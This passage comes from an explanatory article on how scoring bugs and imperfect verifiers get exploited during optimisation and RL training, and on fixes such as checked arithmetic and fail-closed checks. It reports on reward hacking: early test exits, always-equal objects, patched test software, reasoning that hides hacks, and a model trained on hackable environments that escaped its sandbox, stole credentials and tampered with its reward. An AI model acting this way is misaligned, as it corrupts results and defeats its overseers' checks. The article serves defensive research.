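The baseline is the time of the best earlier solution. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

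The formula works only for times at or above the limit. A false time of 10 microseconds would score 5, above the intended maximum of 1, and a time of 0 would make the formula divide by zero. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect the kernel.

This check works like the theorems that exposed AlphaEvolve's impossible scores, but it has similar gaps. A false time of 55 microseconds would score 0.91 without raising suspicion, because it is above the limit. A legitimate kernel might also run faster than the limit allows, because the limit is calculated only from the size of the input, not its contents. If most of the numbers are zero, for instance, a kernel may be able to skip much of the work.

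### A verifier that consults a language model

Some tasks have no single correct output, so a verifier may combine fixed rules with a learned judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on a simulated phone with email, calendar, shopping and other apps. People listed the actions each task requires. The verifier compares this list with every action the assistant takes that changes something, such as sending a message, and ignores actions that only look up information.

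The verifier requires an exact match for identifiers, such as the number of a calendar entry. But an assistant can word a message in many ways, so a language model judges free text against written criteria. Other rules check that the actions happened in an allowed order and on time.

The researchers tested the verifier on 450 attempts that people had already marked and compared it with a language model that judged everything by itself.

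| Measure | Language model alone | Full verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human marks | 72% | 98% |
| Accepted attempts that were correct | 53% | 99% |
| Correct attempts that it accepted | 83% | 95% |

These figures imply that the language model alone wrongly accepted about 100 attempts, and the full verifier only one or two. The fixed rules produced most of that improvement, since the verifier still used a language model for free text.

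The verifier's language model remained a weak point. Code-like strings could overwhelm it, and it accepted them instead of the messages the task required. Froger and colleagues added checks against such hacking to the part of the verifier that compares the content of actions. An exact comparison of identifiers doesn't have this weakness, because a strange string won't match.

NIST, the US standards agency, says that a scoring function must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model. A test on 450 marked attempts mainly measures how well the function captures intent. If none of the attempts contains a string that confuses the judge, the test won't reveal the weakness, and a model that later discovers such a string can use it every time. Fuzzing, which feeds a verifier many unusual inputs, is one way to look for these strings before training begins.

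### How often models exploit their scorers

According to Buntz, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in April 2026 on an agent they had built to exploit benchmark harnesses. They reported that it solved no tasks but scored about 100% on six of eight major agent benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Because the agent was designed to cheat, its scores measure how vulnerable the benchmarks were, not how often an ordinary model would exploit them.

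Models can also find such weaknesses during ordinary training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company's Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, over a weekend of training. Its score of about 64% would have put it ahead of much larger models. Poolside's staff became suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks, and they soon found and fixed the exploit.

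How often a model hacks its reward also depends on what it can see. Buntz cites 2025 tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward. On certain research tasks where the scoring function was visible, the rate reached 100% of attempts.

More recent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker of the AI security company Gray Swan. In December 2026, Fakti.bg reported a reward hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the comparison, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently. The company also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia,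 whose models it ranks.

The test covered 25 scenarios, so cheating in one of them would give a rate of 4%. The 0.8% must therefore come from repeated attempts or finer scoring. With so few scenarios, one that happens to suit or trip up a particular model can noticeably change its rate. Small differences therefore tell us little, but this effect can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Both news reports use "reward hacking" broadly, to cover misspecified objectives as well as scoring bugs, and neither gives separate rates for the two, so these rates do not measure how often models exploit scoring bugs alone. They are better evidence of how readily each model takes available shortcuts than of how many shortcuts exist in the programs that train and test it.

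## How selection and training spread a rare scoring error

A scoring bug does no harm until a candidate triggers it. If the false score is high enough, the optimiser produces more candidates of the same kind. A bug that would almost never appear in testing can therefore determine the result of a whole run.

### Finding the fault

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a fault. A programmer who tries the scorer on 100 candidates has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. If an optimiser tries 200,000 independent candidates, about as many as in one of Feldt's runs, the probability that at least one triggers the fault is:

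1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 86%

An optimiser builds new candidates from old ones that scored well, so real candidates are not independent. This makes an exploit much faster to find if part of it improves the score on its own. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A random search needs about a million attempts to make both at once. If one change alone slightly improves the score, the optimiser keeps it and looks for the other, which takes about 2,000 attempts in total. But if either change alone lowers the score, the optimiser discards it and has to find both together. Candidates also grow more alike during a search, so 200,000 related attempts may explore far fewer possibilities than 200,000 independent ones.

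Language models can do better than chance at finding scoring errors because they can reason about the scorer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model considered making a verification function always return true. Another worked out that it could return success immediately whenever the input was empty. MIRI picked these excerpts because they show hacking, so we can't use them to estimate how common such reasoning is. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four purpose-built games without being told to.

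A model can also know about an exploit but try it too rarely to learn to use it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems with three working exploits. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most settings. When the researchers instead left the exploits out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models learned only when the researchers increased exploration by sampling more answers to each question and letting unlikely answers gain probability faster.

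### From rare to common

Once an exploit has appeared, its growth depends on how much more it earns than the alternatives. A simple model, the exponential update with step size 1, multiplies each behaviour's share by e^reward at every step, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If the exploit earns 1 and honest attempts earn h on average, then:

exploiting share / honest share = starting ratio × e^((1 − h) × steps)

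If 0.1% of attempts use the exploit, the ratio of exploiting attempts to other attempts starts at 1 to 999. Exploiting attempts become the majority once the exponent passes the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9.

| Average honest reward | Steps until the exploit is the majority |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 691 |

A smaller step size would lengthen all of these times by about the same proportion. The exploit spreads fastest on hard tasks because honest attempts there rarely earn any reward. Similarly, Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after they switched to harder problems and kept mainly those that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not solve, so that it scored only about 5% on the resulting set.

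An evolutionary algorithm can spread an exploit just as quickly. If each generation it keeps the better half of 1,000 programs and copies each survivor once, a single top-scoring program becomes 512 after nine generations, provided the copies inherit the exploit.

The table assumes that honest attempts never improve, which fits a model that can choose to try honestly but can't control whether it succeeds. If training can also favour the honest answers that succeed, correct answers and exploiting answers that both earn 1 become more common by the same factor. The ratio between them stays fixed while the wrong answers, which earn 0, disappear. If 20% of answers start out correct and 0.1% exploit the scorer, exploits end up as only 0.5% of answers. On a harder problem, where only 0.01% start out correct and the same 0.1% exploit the scorer, exploits end up as 91%.

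### Extreme rewards

A faulty scorer can also give a bad answer a far higher reward than a correct one. In the exponential update, if a bad answer gets a false reward of 20 and honest answers average 0.2, the ratio of bad to honest answers grows by a factor of about 400 million in one step. Methods that use DeepSeek-AI's advantage formula are less sensitive to the size of the false reward, because they divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the outlier increases.

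Suppose n − 1 answers in a group earn the same reward and one earns d more. The outlier is d(n − 1)/n above the mean, and the standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n. When the formula divides one by the other, d cancels:

advantage of the outlier = √(n − 1)

In a group of 64, the outlier has an advantage of about 7.9 and the others have −0.13 each, whether its reward exceeds theirs by 1 or by 1,000,000. A false reward of a million therefore affects the model's update no more than the reward for a correct answer that is the only success in its group.

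The false reward also nearly erases the differences in advantage among the other answers. Suppose about half of the other 63 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Without the outlier, a correct answer's advantage would be about 2 higher than a wrong one's. An outlier of a million shrinks that difference to about 0.000008, so the model learns almost nothing from this group except to repeat the faulty answer.

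Still larger rewards run into the limits of the number format.

| False reward in a group of 64, others 0 | Its advantage in single precision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7.9 | Training reinforces the bad answer |
| 10³⁰ | 0 | The group teaches nothing |
| Infinity | NaN | All 64 advantages are NaN |

A reward of 10³⁰ gets an advantage of 0 because squaring its deviation overflows, which makes the standard deviation infinite. An infinite reward usually breaks training visibly, because the NaN spreads to the model's parameters and the model stops producing usable text. A reward of a million is harder to notice because the advantages look ordinary. It would be visible in the raw rewards, and clipping those to their proper range before standardising would at least preserve the differences among the other rewards.

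### Errors that earn the same as correct answers

Most verifiers for language models give a reward of exactly 1 to every answer they accept, so a fault can't be spotted from an extreme value. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied this case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They call an accepted wrong answer a hack and track the hacked share, the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks.

In the exponential update this share never changes. A neural network, however, uses the same parameters for all its answers, so making one answer more probable changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues treated training as a continuous process and showed that the hacked share grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive:

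- **Leakage** is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. If correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected ones, for example, and hacks are shorter still, then training towards short answers spreads hacks. Leakage can also be negative.
- **Hack bias** is never negative. Hacks influence the update in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more they tend to grow.

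The smallest example has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. When the hacked share is q, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hack gains on the correct answer only if it already makes up more than half of what the verifier accepts. Shared parameters can lower that threshold, as in one of the researchers' simulations, where a hacked share that started at 30% rose throughout while correctness first improved and then fell. When the share started at 10%, correctness improved along with the reward.

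The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

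This large gap is weak evidence about rare exploits, because the researchers had planted the exploit, made it common and put it in every prompt. Before reinforcement learning began, they had trained the model on examples of which 30% were hacks and 30% were correct.

More generally, Moya and colleagues argue that a monitor cannot tell whether accepted answers are correct if it uses only the record of prompts, answers, rewards and parameter updates. If the same verifier accepts the same answers in two training runs, this record has the same statistics in both, even if every accepted answer is correct in one run and half are wrong in the other. They also prove that no automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers.

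People often have information beyond the score. Feldt knew that braking an aircraft was a hard problem, and the AlphaEvolve researchers had theorems that ruled out some of their scores. Moya and colleagues get this information from audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method lowers the probability of the hacks that the audits find, but removes any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in acceptance. If acceptance keeps rising while hacks decline, correct answers must be replacing them.

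In the digit task, this raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The smaller sample probably worked well because the hacks were so alike. The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than the experiment suggests. It holds only if the audits cover every hack the model produces and the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The mathematics checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey often rejected correct answers.

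### Random noise and repeatable errors

Some researchers are less worried about imperfect verifiers. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that models tolerate random errors in up to 15% of rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers an explanation based on a quantity called J. This is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. Wrong answers take over if J is negative but die out if it is positive, in which case the noise only slows their decline.

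But an average can hide a repeatable bug. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and only one wrong answer in 100,000, but always accepts that one. J is almost exactly 1, yet a model that finds the bug can earn the full reward every time by repeating that answer, which it couldn't do if the error were random. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kazuki Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to an arithmetic verifier. The results ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would occur.

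Arunkumar and colleagues used their access-control task to measure such damage exactly. A model had to cite which of ten facts explained a decision, and the researchers could calculate whether each cited fact mattered. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against several degraded verifiers and also scored every answer with the exact verifier. The model's true score started at 0.731. Two scores in a table entry come from two runs.

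| Verifier used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Asks only whether the cited facts are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Asks only whether the answer includes the necessary facts | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact with a probability of 5% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each fact with a probability of 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
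| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify the cited facts | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient could not detect padding, so the model learned to cite as many as eight facts where three would do. In one run, this verifier gave a score of 0.940 to answers whose true score was 0.667. The objective was misspecified here, but a bug that ignored padding would have produced the same rewards. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every answer earned 1, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

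The missing rule was harmless because that verifier still ranked most explanations correctly, and the advantage formula depends mainly on ranking. The poor results at 15% noise don't contradict the earlier finding, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts corrupts about 80% of answers. In an earlier version of the training code, which did not limit the size of each update, the same noise made the true score collapse to 0.083.

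To compare the verifiers, the researchers measured each one's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then fitted a formula for damage, meaning the loss in true score compared with exact training:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps that update the model

The constant k was 1.81 for verifiers that scored explanations too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored them too low. With a selection error of 0.2 and an update at every step, the predicted damage is 0.36 for an overly generous verifier and 0.15 for an overly strict one. Per unit of error, wrongly given credit was about 2.3 times as harmful as wrongly withheld credit. The researchers argue that this is because a model can learn to repeat whatever earns undeserved credit, whereas undeserved penalties mostly waste good answers.

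The direction of this result is better supported than its size. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3. A replication with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the padding exploit was 0.218 in the original experiment but 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs, and the researchers could not explain the difference. All the models were small, and all the main experiments used one kind of task. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics in which random false negatives did more harm than random false positives. The two findings are compatible if generous errors are especially harmful only when a model can trigger them at will.

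### Selection and prompts

An optimiser can exploit a scorer without changing a model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training with generating several answers and keeping the one with the best score, and with revising the model's instructions.

If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 100,000, it appears among 100 sampled answers only about 0.1% of the time. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so the next question starts with the same low probability. Training, by contrast, makes the exploit more probable for later questions too. But with enough samples, selection alone can find very rare errors. Wahi gives a small example with five possible outputs. The scorer gives its top mark to an output that is almost worthless and has a probability of only 0.5%. His numbers give these averages:

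| Samples per question | Score of the selected output | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A few samples help, because the scorer is right about most outputs. With hundreds, selection mostly finds the scorer's mistake.

A revised prompt persists like a trained parameter, so one new sentence can bring an exploit into every later answer. But people can read the prompt, compare it with the previous version and undo the change. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, an automatic revision raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

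The three methods can't be ranked by risk just from how far each can move a model from its usual behaviour. For selection from n samples, that distance, measured as KL divergence from the original model, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 samples. But a small move can be enough if the error is on an output the model already produces often. When Wahi put the scorer's largest error on the most common output, a restricted method that stood in for prompt revision cut the true quality from 0.31 to 0.04. His comparison shows that no fixed ranking holds, but it can't show which method is riskiest in practice because it uses invented probabilities and no new language model experiments.

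### Changes outside the faulty task

So far the damage has stayed within the incorrectly scored task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, suggested that it can spread beyond that task. According to Golechha and colleagues, the researchers gave a model knowledge of three exploits, then trained it on programming tasks where those exploits worked. The model could end the tests early with exit code 0, return an object that tests as equal to everything, or alter the testing software to report failures as passes.

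The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models that learned the exploits also drifted into deception and sabotage. Telling the models firmly not to hack made this worse. A model that hacks anyway is rewarded for disobeying, so training may reinforce disobedience in general. One of the researchers' remedies, inoculation prompting, tells the model that the exploit is acceptable in this task, so using it doesn't break a rule. This limits the wider effects, but the model can still earn the false reward. The researchers also recommended preventing the exploits and using more varied safety training.

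Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks. They reproduced the hacking but found wider misbehaviour only in some tests. One model trained on the invented documents gave misaligned answers in 65% of attempts at a test about framing a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of attempts at the other three tests listed for it. They also found that a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its original behaviour, led models to hack while their written reasoning described an honest solution, so anyone relying on that reasoning to detect hacking would have missed it.

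Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how often such problems arise in commercial training. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (tasks combined with their scorers) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, but gives no separate figure for scoring bugs. It says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

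To find out what these faults could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that in simulated security tests the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared well behaved when a test had no obvious grader, and the researchers say ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed the problem.

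The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that training in these environments caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which mixes hackable environments with many sound ones. Anthropic ran the experiment after its production models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and it suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic later assessed those incidents and could not identify a single root cause.

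## Safer arithmetic and scoring rules, and what each leaves open

Developers can remove many of these faults by changing the scorer rather than the training method. But each fix covers only one step of the calculation, so it doesn't help if a number is already wrong when it reaches that step or if the candidate can alter the result afterwards.

### Wider numbers and checked operations

The easiest way to postpone an overflow is to use a wider number format. A signed 64-bit integer holds values up to about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so a counter that goes up a billion times a second would take 292 years to reach that limit. It uses twice the memory of a 32-bit integer.

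Multiplication uses up the extra room much faster. If a program starts with 10 and keeps squaring the result, a 32-bit integer overflows at the fourth squaring and a 64-bit integer at the fifth. Double precision gives infinity at the ninth. Python's own integers never overflow, but they need more memory as they grow. After 30 squarings the number takes about 450 megabytes, and after 40 it would need about 450 gigabytes. The scorer then crashes instead of overflowing, and the score depends on how the harness handles a crash.

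Checked operations deal with the overflow itself. Rust, a programming language designed for reliability, lets the programmer choose what happens each time. ANSSI's *Integer operations*, guidance from the French cybersecurity agency, uses the example of adding 50 to 242 in an unsigned 8-bit integer, which can't hold 292. A reader's comment on the news site LWN lists the available kinds of addition, which would give these results:

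| Kind of addition | Result of 242 + 50 | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping | 36 | The false number looks ordinary |
| Saturating | 255 | The excess is lost |
| Overflowing | 36, with a warning flag | The programmer may ignore the flag |
| Checked | No number | The programmer must decide what to use instead |

Checked addition is the best choice for most scorers, because it returns no number when a sum overflows, so an overflow can't be misread as a small number. It requires an extra test at each operation and some code to handle the failure. If that code replaces every missing number with 0, the bug returns and an enormous force again counts as no force.

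Saturating arithmetic, which stops an overflowing number at the largest storable value, is safe only if that value scores badly. A braking force that saturates still exceeds the force limit, so the candidate fails. But if the score is the distance a robot walks, a faulty distance that saturates gets the highest possible score.

### What programming languages do by default

A programmer who chooses nothing gets the language's default, and the defaults differ.

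| Language | Default for an integer that is too large | How to get an error instead |
|---|---|---|
| C | Undefined if signed, wraps if unsigned | Compiler options, or the checked functions added in 2023 |
| Java | Wraps | Methods such as `Math.addExact` |
| Rust | Stops in a debug build, normally wraps in a release build | The `overflow-checks` setting, or checked operations |
| Python | Built-in integers grow, NumPy's fixed-width integers wrap | Set a limit and test for it |

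C is the most dangerous of the four because its compilers are allowed to optimise code as if signed overflow never happens. Suppose a programmer adds a positive number b to a, then checks for wraparound by testing whether the sum is smaller than a. Without overflow the sum can never be smaller, so the compiler may delete the test. The programmer has to test before adding, by checking whether a is greater than the largest storable value minus b.

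*Behavior not considered unsafe*, a page of the Rust reference manual, treats any accidental overflow as the programmer's error. The Rust Foundation's *Types and Traits*, a draft safety guideline, tells programmers not to rely on implicit wrapping and to explicitly choose a checked, saturating or wrapping operation. For scoring code, the easiest protection is to turn on `overflow-checks` for the long optimisation run as well as for testing.

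These defaults apply only to integers. In C, Java and Rust, a floating-point calculation that overflows normally gives infinity and continues. Python is inconsistent, since multiplying the floating-point number 10²⁰⁰ by itself gives infinity, but raising it to the power of 2 stops the program with an error. Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form can therefore turn a crash into an infinite score.

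### Exact fractions and intervals

Rounding is a separate problem, and a program can avoid it by storing fractions as pairs of whole numbers. It then stores 1/3 exactly, and three thirds add up to exactly 1. Georgiev and colleagues had to use extended precision and exact fractions in AlphaEvolve's scorer for one family of upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space.

Arithmetic with exact fractions slows down as the numerators and denominators grow. If a program squares 1/3 ten times in a row, the denominator has 489 digits. Fractions also can't represent most square roots, sines or exponentials exactly, and using them doesn't undo rounding that has already happened. For example, converting Python's floating-point 0.1 into a fraction gives 3602879701896397/36028797018963968, slightly more than 1/10.

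Interval arithmetic tracks how large the rounding error could be by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. After every operation, the program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them.

Suppose a scorer that keeps only three decimal places checks whether three circles, each 0.3334 wide, fit side by side in a box of width 1. They don't, because their total width is 1.0002. Ordinary rounding stores each width as 0.333 and gives a total of 0.999, so the circles pass. Interval arithmetic stores each width as a range from 0.333 to 0.334, which puts the total between 0.999 and 1.002. The scorer accepts a candidate only if the whole range is within the limit, so it rejects the circles.

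However, the same scorer also rejects three circles of width exactly 1/3, which do fit. Six decimal places would be enough to show that the wider circles don't fit, but would only place the total for the exact thirds between 0.999999 and 1.000002. Settling that case requires exact fractions, because the range would still include values above and below 1 however many decimal places were used.

Intervals can also be much wider than necessary when a variable appears twice in a formula. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − x, and interval arithmetic puts x(1 − x) between 0 and 1, although the product never exceeds 0.25. Splitting the range of x into ten equal parts lowers the upper bound to 0.3, and splitting it into a hundred lowers the bound to 0.255, but each part needs its own calculation.

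In return, intervals cover the gaps between sample points. For −sin²(100πx), which is negative only between the points of a 0.01 grid, an interval test would evaluate the whole range of x from 0 to 0.01 at once. The result would be an interval from −1 to 0, so the scorer couldn't confirm that the function is never negative.

Reliable rounding need not make a program slow. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes a program that calculates the probability of reaching a goal when both choices and chance affect the outcome. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability, rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and narrows the gap step by step. The error in the answer is at most the remaining gap. In the paper's tests, the program was competitive with hand-optimised, unverified programs.

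A scorer can also protect a single comparison without using intervals throughout. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) gives the example of a function that returns −s/v if s × v is negative and 0 otherwise. Near zero, rounding can give the product the wrong sign, so the program takes the wrong branch. The rewritten function uses a limit, e, on the rounding error. It returns −s/v only if the product is below −e, returns 0 only if the product is at least e, and otherwise returns a special value. A scorer that treats the special value as a failure can't accept a candidate because of that rounding error. Finding e by hand is laborious, but tools such as Gappa, described in *Trusting Computations* (2012), can help by using intervals to check claims about rounding errors.

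However, an interval encloses the value of the formula in the code, even if it is the wrong formula. The straight lines in AlphaEvolve's triangle problem would have given too small an area even with perfect arithmetic.

### Compilers that remove NaN tests

After the arithmetic, the scorer compares the result with a limit. A programmer can write that comparison so that NaN fails it, but the compiler can undo this protection.

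The C and C++ compilers GCC and Clang offer an option, `-ffast-math`, that makes calculations faster. It includes `-ffinite-math-only`, which lets the compiler assume that no NaN or infinity occurs. According to *trouble with -ffinite-math-only* (Taylor, 2010), the resulting optimisations mainly affect comparisons.

*Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021) shows that this option lets a compiler replace "if x > y, do A, otherwise do B" with "if x ≤ y, do B, otherwise do A". Normally the compiler can't do this, because a NaN leads to B in the original and A in the replacement. The option may therefore turn a safe "accept if" rule into a "reject if" rule that lets NaN through.

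An explicit test for NaN may not work. C's `isnan` function should return true for NaN, but GCC can assume that no NaN exists and replace the call with "false". Schaeffer (2014) reported in *isnan fails with -ffast-math* that the function worked in GCC 4.7 but stopped working in 4.8.1. A compiler upgrade can therefore disable a scorer's NaN check even if the scorer's code hasn't changed.

Compiler developers have disagreed about whether fast-math mode should remove `isnan` checks. In the online discussion *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*, one developer proposed that Clang keep them, as Intel's and Microsoft's compilers did. He described a program that used NaN to mark items to skip. Its calculations never produced a NaN, so fast-math mode was otherwise suitable, but without `isnan` the program couldn't find the marked items. Chris Tetreault replied that a programmer who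 turns on fast-math mode promises that the code has no NaNs, so checking for them makes no sense.

Tetreault's argument is reasonable for a program whose author controls all the numbers. In a scorer, the candidate supplies some of them, and an optimiser may favour candidates that produce a NaN. Nobody can honestly make that promise for a scorer, so it should be compiled without the option.

GCC leaves `-ffast-math` off by default. *Problems with -ffast-math and isnan*, a 2006 GCC bug report, quotes the manual's warning that no general optimisation level should turn it on, but the later level `-Ofast` does. One programmer in that report decided to have his code check for `__FAST_MATH__`, a marker that GCC sets when the option is on. Scoring code could include the same check and stop compilation if the marker is set. It could also detect NaN and infinity by reading a number's stored bits as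 an integer and checking whether all the exponent bits are 1. The compiler's assumption about floating-point numbers doesn't affect this integer comparison.

### A force check that fails closed

The following faulty check, modelled on the limit in Feldt's braking task, fails a landing only if it finds an excessive force:

```
force = recorded force, or 0 if there is none
if force > 360000:
    return FAIL
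return PASS
```

The repaired version fails closed, because it passes a candidate only after it has confirmed everything it needs:

```
if there is no recorded force:
    return FAIL
if force is not a finite number:
    return FAIL
if force >= 0 and force <= 360000:
    return PASS
return FAIL
```

The table compares the two on seven inputs. In the examples of wraparound, the simulator stores the force in a signed 32-bit integer.

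| Recorded force | How it arose | Faulty check | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | Normal braking | Pass | Pass |
| 500,000 | Braking too hard | Fail | Fail |
| −1,294,967,296 | 3,000,000,000 wrapped | **Pass** | Fail |
| Infinity | Floating-point overflow | Fail | Fail |
| NaN | Undefined calculation | **Pass** | Fail |
| Missing | The simulator crashed | **Pass** | Fail |
| 250,004 | 4,295,217,300 wrapped | **Pass** | **Pass** |

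The test for a finite number is useful even though the range test already rejects NaN and infinity, because another programmer may later rearrange the range test. The finite test also rejects text and other objects, including a Python object written to pass every comparison.

The last row passes the check because the force had already wrapped into the permitted range. A force of 250,004 newtons is possible, so testing that number alone cannot reveal the error.

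### Bounds on every intermediate quantity

The scorer has to check the numbers that go into the force to catch the wrapped value. Suppose the simulator multiplies the brake pressure by 50 to get the force. The candidate in the last row of the table set the pressure to 85,904,346. If the real brakes can't exceed a pressure of 20,000, the simulator can reject anything above that before it multiplies. The largest possible force is then 1,000,000, which fits in 32 bits, so this multiplication can't overflow.

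Bounds checks must start with the candidate's raw output. If the simulator first stores an out-of-range pressure in too narrow a format, the value could wrap into the permitted range and pass the check.

Simulation results can also be checked against physical laws. Feldt's most energetic aircraft needs an average force of about 263,000 newtons to stop within the permitted distance. If a constant 250,004 newtons stops it within that distance in the simulator, the result is wrong. This check is weaker for light aircraft, because 250,004 newtons is more than enough to stop them. A similar comparison of energies would probably have exposed the programs in Feldt's 2002 account, which stopped the aircraft without using any energy.

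Someone has to work out a sensible bound for each quantity. A bound that is too loose lets errors through, and one that is too tight rejects unusual but valid solutions. Bounds can also miss false values that are physically plausible.

### Requiring evidence of success

A missing error message is weak evidence that a program works. If a test suite has 40 tests, the harness should require 40 named results, each marked as passed, rather than accept an exit code of 0. A program that ends the tests early will then fail because results are missing.

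SOL-ExecBench (Lin et al.) follows this principle. Each kernel's output must have the right shape and data type and match the reference. The harness rejects unexpected infinities and NaNs, as well as all-zero output when the reference isn't all zeros. A kernel that fails scores 0 and still counts in the benchmark's average, so failures can't raise the average by being left out.

The test for zeros rejects a kernel that outputs only zeros, which would otherwise pass if every correct value is below 0.001 and the scorer allows an absolute error of 0.001. But a kernel that outputs 0.0001 everywhere could still pass. The tolerance has to be small compared with the correct values for the comparison to catch wrong outputs reliably.

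The harness also requires the output to be an ordinary PyTorch array, not an object that imitates one. Some agents had returned objects that did no calculation until the correctness check compared them with the reference, after the timer had stopped.

Failing closed can penalise good candidates for faults they didn't cause, such as a full disk or a broken network connection. The harness can repeat such runs, but only up to a limit, after which it must record a failure. If it dropped failed runs, a candidate could benefit from crashing whenever it would otherwise score badly.

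A finite minimum score for failures is also safer than minus infinity, because a single score of minus infinity turns all the advantages in a language model's training group into NaN.

If every invalid candidate gets the same minimum score, however, the scores don't show which ones are nearly valid. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better and faster than a count of contacts would have.

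Another problem given to AlphaEvolve shows how a graded score can still fail closed. The system had to choose as many whole numbers as possible from 1 to N, subject to a rule about every pair of chosen numbers. The score was the chosen share of the N numbers, minus 1 for each pair that broke the rule. Since the share can't exceed 1, the penalty for a single violation is at least as large as any possible gain, and it brings the score down to 0 or below. Only valid sets can therefore score above 0, but an invalid set still scores higher as its violations decrease.

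### Reward clipping

Reward clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. With a range from −1 to 1, a false reward of a million becomes 1.

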